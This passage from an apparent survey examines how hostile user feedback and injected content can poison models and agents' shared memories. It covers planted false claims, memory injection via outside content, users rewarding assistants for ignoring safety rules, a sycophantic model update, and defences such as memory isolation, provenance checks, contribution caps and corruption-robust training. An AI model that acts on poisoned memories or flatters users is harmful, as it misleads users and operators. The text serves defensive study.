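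Honest mistakes do less damage than the same number of hostile votes, because mistakes go in both directions and partly cancel, while an attacker's votes all go the same way. An attacker can also choose which subjects to vote on. This may explain why, in the table, five times as much ordinary feedback lowered the success rate of the false news only from 85% to 73%. The ordinary votes concerned unrelated requests, and Zephyr had already trained on that dataset, so they did little to contradict the false headlines. If nobody else rates a subject, the attacker supplies all the feedback on it, however many people use the model.

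Still, the attacker cast between 9% and 40% of the votes in these tests. A large service might collect a million ratings for one update, so an attacker who submitted a thousand would account for 0.1% of them. The results in the table don't establish that an attack would work with so small a share.

### Who is harmed

When an agent adapts to only one person, a corrupted profile mainly harms that person. Hostile feedback would have to come from someone with access to the account, so the more likely danger is outside content that the assistant reads. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that hostile content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store invented memories about a user, which could affect later conversations. Users may also act in bad faith themselves, for example by rewarding an assistant for ignoring its safety rules. This harms the operator and anyone the user turns the assistant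 against.

In a team, one member's judgements can affect everyone else's work. *SMSR* (2026) cites an earlier attack on shared memory that planted its records about 98% of the time. Shared memory can also spread one user's instructions when nobody intends harm. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o agents that shared a memory of past work or a conversation history. One user might say that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the agent would then apply that definition when a colleague meant the calendar year.

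Such conventions changed the agent's output in 57 to 71% of runs on later tasks. Yang and colleagues chose tasks related to the conventions, so the rate in ordinary work would be lower. But the errors can be hard to notice. In one of the study's two hospital databases, nearly all failures were confident wrong answers, which a colleague would have no obvious reason to doubt.

If a company trains one model on all its users' feedback, the harm from bad-faith feedback can reach people who have no connection with the attacker and cannot see the attacker's votes. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists gaming user ratings as a way to change a model without access to a company's internal systems.

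### Keeping lessons private

The simplest defence is to let each person's judgements affect only that person's agent, so votes cast in one account can't alter what the agent tells anyone else. Separate storage also protects privacy. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests with synthetic users in which splitting the memory by user, or checking who owned each entry, stopped one user's records from reaching another.

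The drawback of not sharing experience between users is that every agent has to learn common lessons for itself. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested sharing on web navigation, personal assistance and coding, using four language models. With all four, agents that drew on other users' experience did better than agents limited to their own user's history. Sharing helped most when the user had little relevant history, as in few-shot adaptation.

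ShareMem, the method in that study, is designed to keep most of this benefit by separating two kinds of knowledge. The shared memory records how to do a task and which preferences matter for it, while each user's own memory holds the preferences themselves. For example, an agent could learn from a traveller's colleagues to check her seat preference before booking, then look up whether she likes the aisle. A colleague's vote for window seats would not affect her booking.

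An attacker could still corrupt the shared procedures. Yang and colleagues tried to prevent unwanted transfer by having a language model rewrite each interaction without its local conventions before it entered the shared memory. If the model couldn't separate those conventions from the rest, it stored nothing.

| Shared memory | Outputs changed, no cleaning | Outputs changed, with cleaning |
|---|---|---|
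| Workplace conversations | 57% | 6% |
| Hospital database, eICU | 71% | 33% |
| Hospital database, MIMIC-III | 60% | 41% |

Cleaning worked well for conversations, but the hospital agents also stored program code, and the cleaner rewrote only the text around it. A rule for rounding costs might disappear from the description but remain in the code, which the agent then copied. Conventions about the whole procedure were the hardest to remove, and on MIMIC-III their rate fell only from 44% to 41%. The users in these tests were honest, and someone who deliberately hid an instruction in the code would presumably be harder to stop. The results also don't show how much useful experience the cleaning removed.

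### Checking and limiting contributors

An agent can check where a judgement came from before learning from it. This stops a web page from posing as the user, but a strict check may also block genuine changes in preference. *CAPTURE* (2026) measured both kinds of error on 480 simulated histories of personalised agents. A system that checked only the source of new information had a poisoning rate of 20.0% and followed 74.1% of genuine changes. The paper's own system, which tries to tell genuine changes from attacks, lowered the poisoning rate to 11.5% and followed 83.5% of genuine changes. The simulated attackers used a fixed strategy, and attackers who adapted to the defence might do better.

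Warnings in the prompt seem less dependable, since *Hidden in Memory* found that they worked inconsistently across models and against attackers who adapted. Detectors that read a model's internal activations distinguished injected content from other content with AUC scores of 0.93 to 0.99, where guessing scores 0.5. But a detector built for one model and used on another scored only 0.74 to 0.85, so developers would probably need to build one for each model.

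None of this stops the attacker in Hilel and colleagues' study, who is a real user casting his own votes. One remedy is to check the claim instead of the person. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) uses a language-model judge to decide which claims a continually learning model may learn. Such a judge could reject a false claim about interest rates, but it couldn't verify feedback that reports should be short, because that is a preference and no evidence can settle it.

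Another remedy is to limit how much any one person can contribute. Suppose nine members of a team each give an agent ten judgements and a tenth gives it a hundred. The tenth then supplies 53% of the evidence. If the agent counts at most ten judgements from each person, that share falls to 10%, and an attacker would need ten accounts to regain a majority. The limit therefore works only if the system can tell when several accounts belong to the same person.

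It also discards 90 of the 190 judgements. If the busiest contributor is the team's most experienced member, the agent loses much of its best feedback. A similar rule would let each lesson affect only the person who taught it until, say, three colleagues had taught the agent the same thing. If a different colleague runs into the problem each week, the shared fix arrives two weeks later. A good lesson that only one specialist knows would never reach the others. Researchers have published little on the downsides of such limits in real systems.

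### Training that tolerates some corruption

Training can also ignore the comparisons that fit worst with the others. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that a method of this kind can limit the damage. They suppose that an attacker sees all N comparisons and changes up to a share ε of them however he likes. The method fits the reward model's weights θ to the comparisons that the model can explain best:

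$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \; \max_{|S| = (1-\varepsilon)N} \; \sum_{n \in S} \log P_\theta(o_n \mid x_n)$$

Here o_n is the person's answer in comparison n, x_n is the difference between the features of the two behaviours, and S is the set of comparisons that the method keeps. In practice, the method fits the weights, sets aside the fraction ε of comparisons that these weights predict worst, and refits the weights to the rest. It repeats this until the fit stops improving. A second algorithm, which also tolerates corrupted data, then learns a policy from the estimated reward.

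In the most favourable case, the reward that this policy loses compared with the best possible policy is at most a constant times

$$\frac{H^3 + \sqrt{Hd}}{\xi}\; \varepsilon^{1-o(1)}$$

H is the number of steps in the task, d is the number of features, and ξ measures how well the comparisons cover those features. The exponent of ε approaches 1 as ε shrinks, so when few comparisons are corrupted, halving their share roughly halves the bound.

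The proof needs strong assumptions:

- The reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in PReF, and the same features determine how the agent's actions change its situation.
- Honest answers follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The comparisons vary every feature and every combination of features.
- The developer knows the largest share of comparisons that an attacker could have corrupted.
- The number of comparisons is large, and grows at least in proportion to 1/ε². Otherwise chance errors would outweigh the corruption.

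The third assumption fails for the invented animals, because honest users had presumably never rated an answer about them. Under weaker assumptions about coverage, Mandal and colleagues' bounds grow with the square root or fourth root of the corrupted share, ε. With a fourth root, halving the bound requires cutting ε to a sixteenth of its value. They ran preliminary simulations in a simple grid world but did not test the method on language models.

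Because the guarantees require many comparisons, none applies to a profile built from ten. Suppose the manager picks the short draft eight times and the long one twice. An agent that assumes up to 20% of the choices are hostile will discard the two long ones. That is correct if a colleague made those two choices. But if the manager made them because she wanted more detail in the two reports for her board, the agent has discarded the only evidence of that preference.

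### Testing an update and undoing it

A company can test a new version before releasing it, but general tests are unlikely to reveal a narrow attack. In Hilel and colleagues' experiments, scores on a short version of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at around 60% while the model learned the false claims. It would be better to choose test questions based on the feedback. If an unusual number of votes concern one company or one kind of code, developers can ask the old and new models ordinary questions about that subject and compare the answers. Someone has to review the differences, which delays even harmless updates.

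If an attack gets through, the operator can go back to an earlier version of the model. OpenAI rolled back its sycophantic GPT-4o update in about a day, but users had already spent several days with the faulty model. Rollback also removes whatever the model has learned from honest users since the earlier version. To remove only the attacker's influence from a model's weights, a company generally has to retrain from the earlier version without his votes, so it must have kept both that version and a record of the votes. Alternatively, it can train the current model further on clean data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this has worked quite well in some tests, but that it needs extra data and computation and isn't always effective.

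Notes are easier to delete than changes to weights, provided the operator can find them all. An agent may have used a false note to write others, which remain after the first is gone. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a service that records where each entry came from and which entries derive from it, so an operator could trace the notes that came from a false one. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) recommends letting users of a shared memory inspect and delete what an agent has learned from them. That would help an honest user correct a mistake, but an attacker has no reason to delete his own entries, so someone else needs the authority to delete them.
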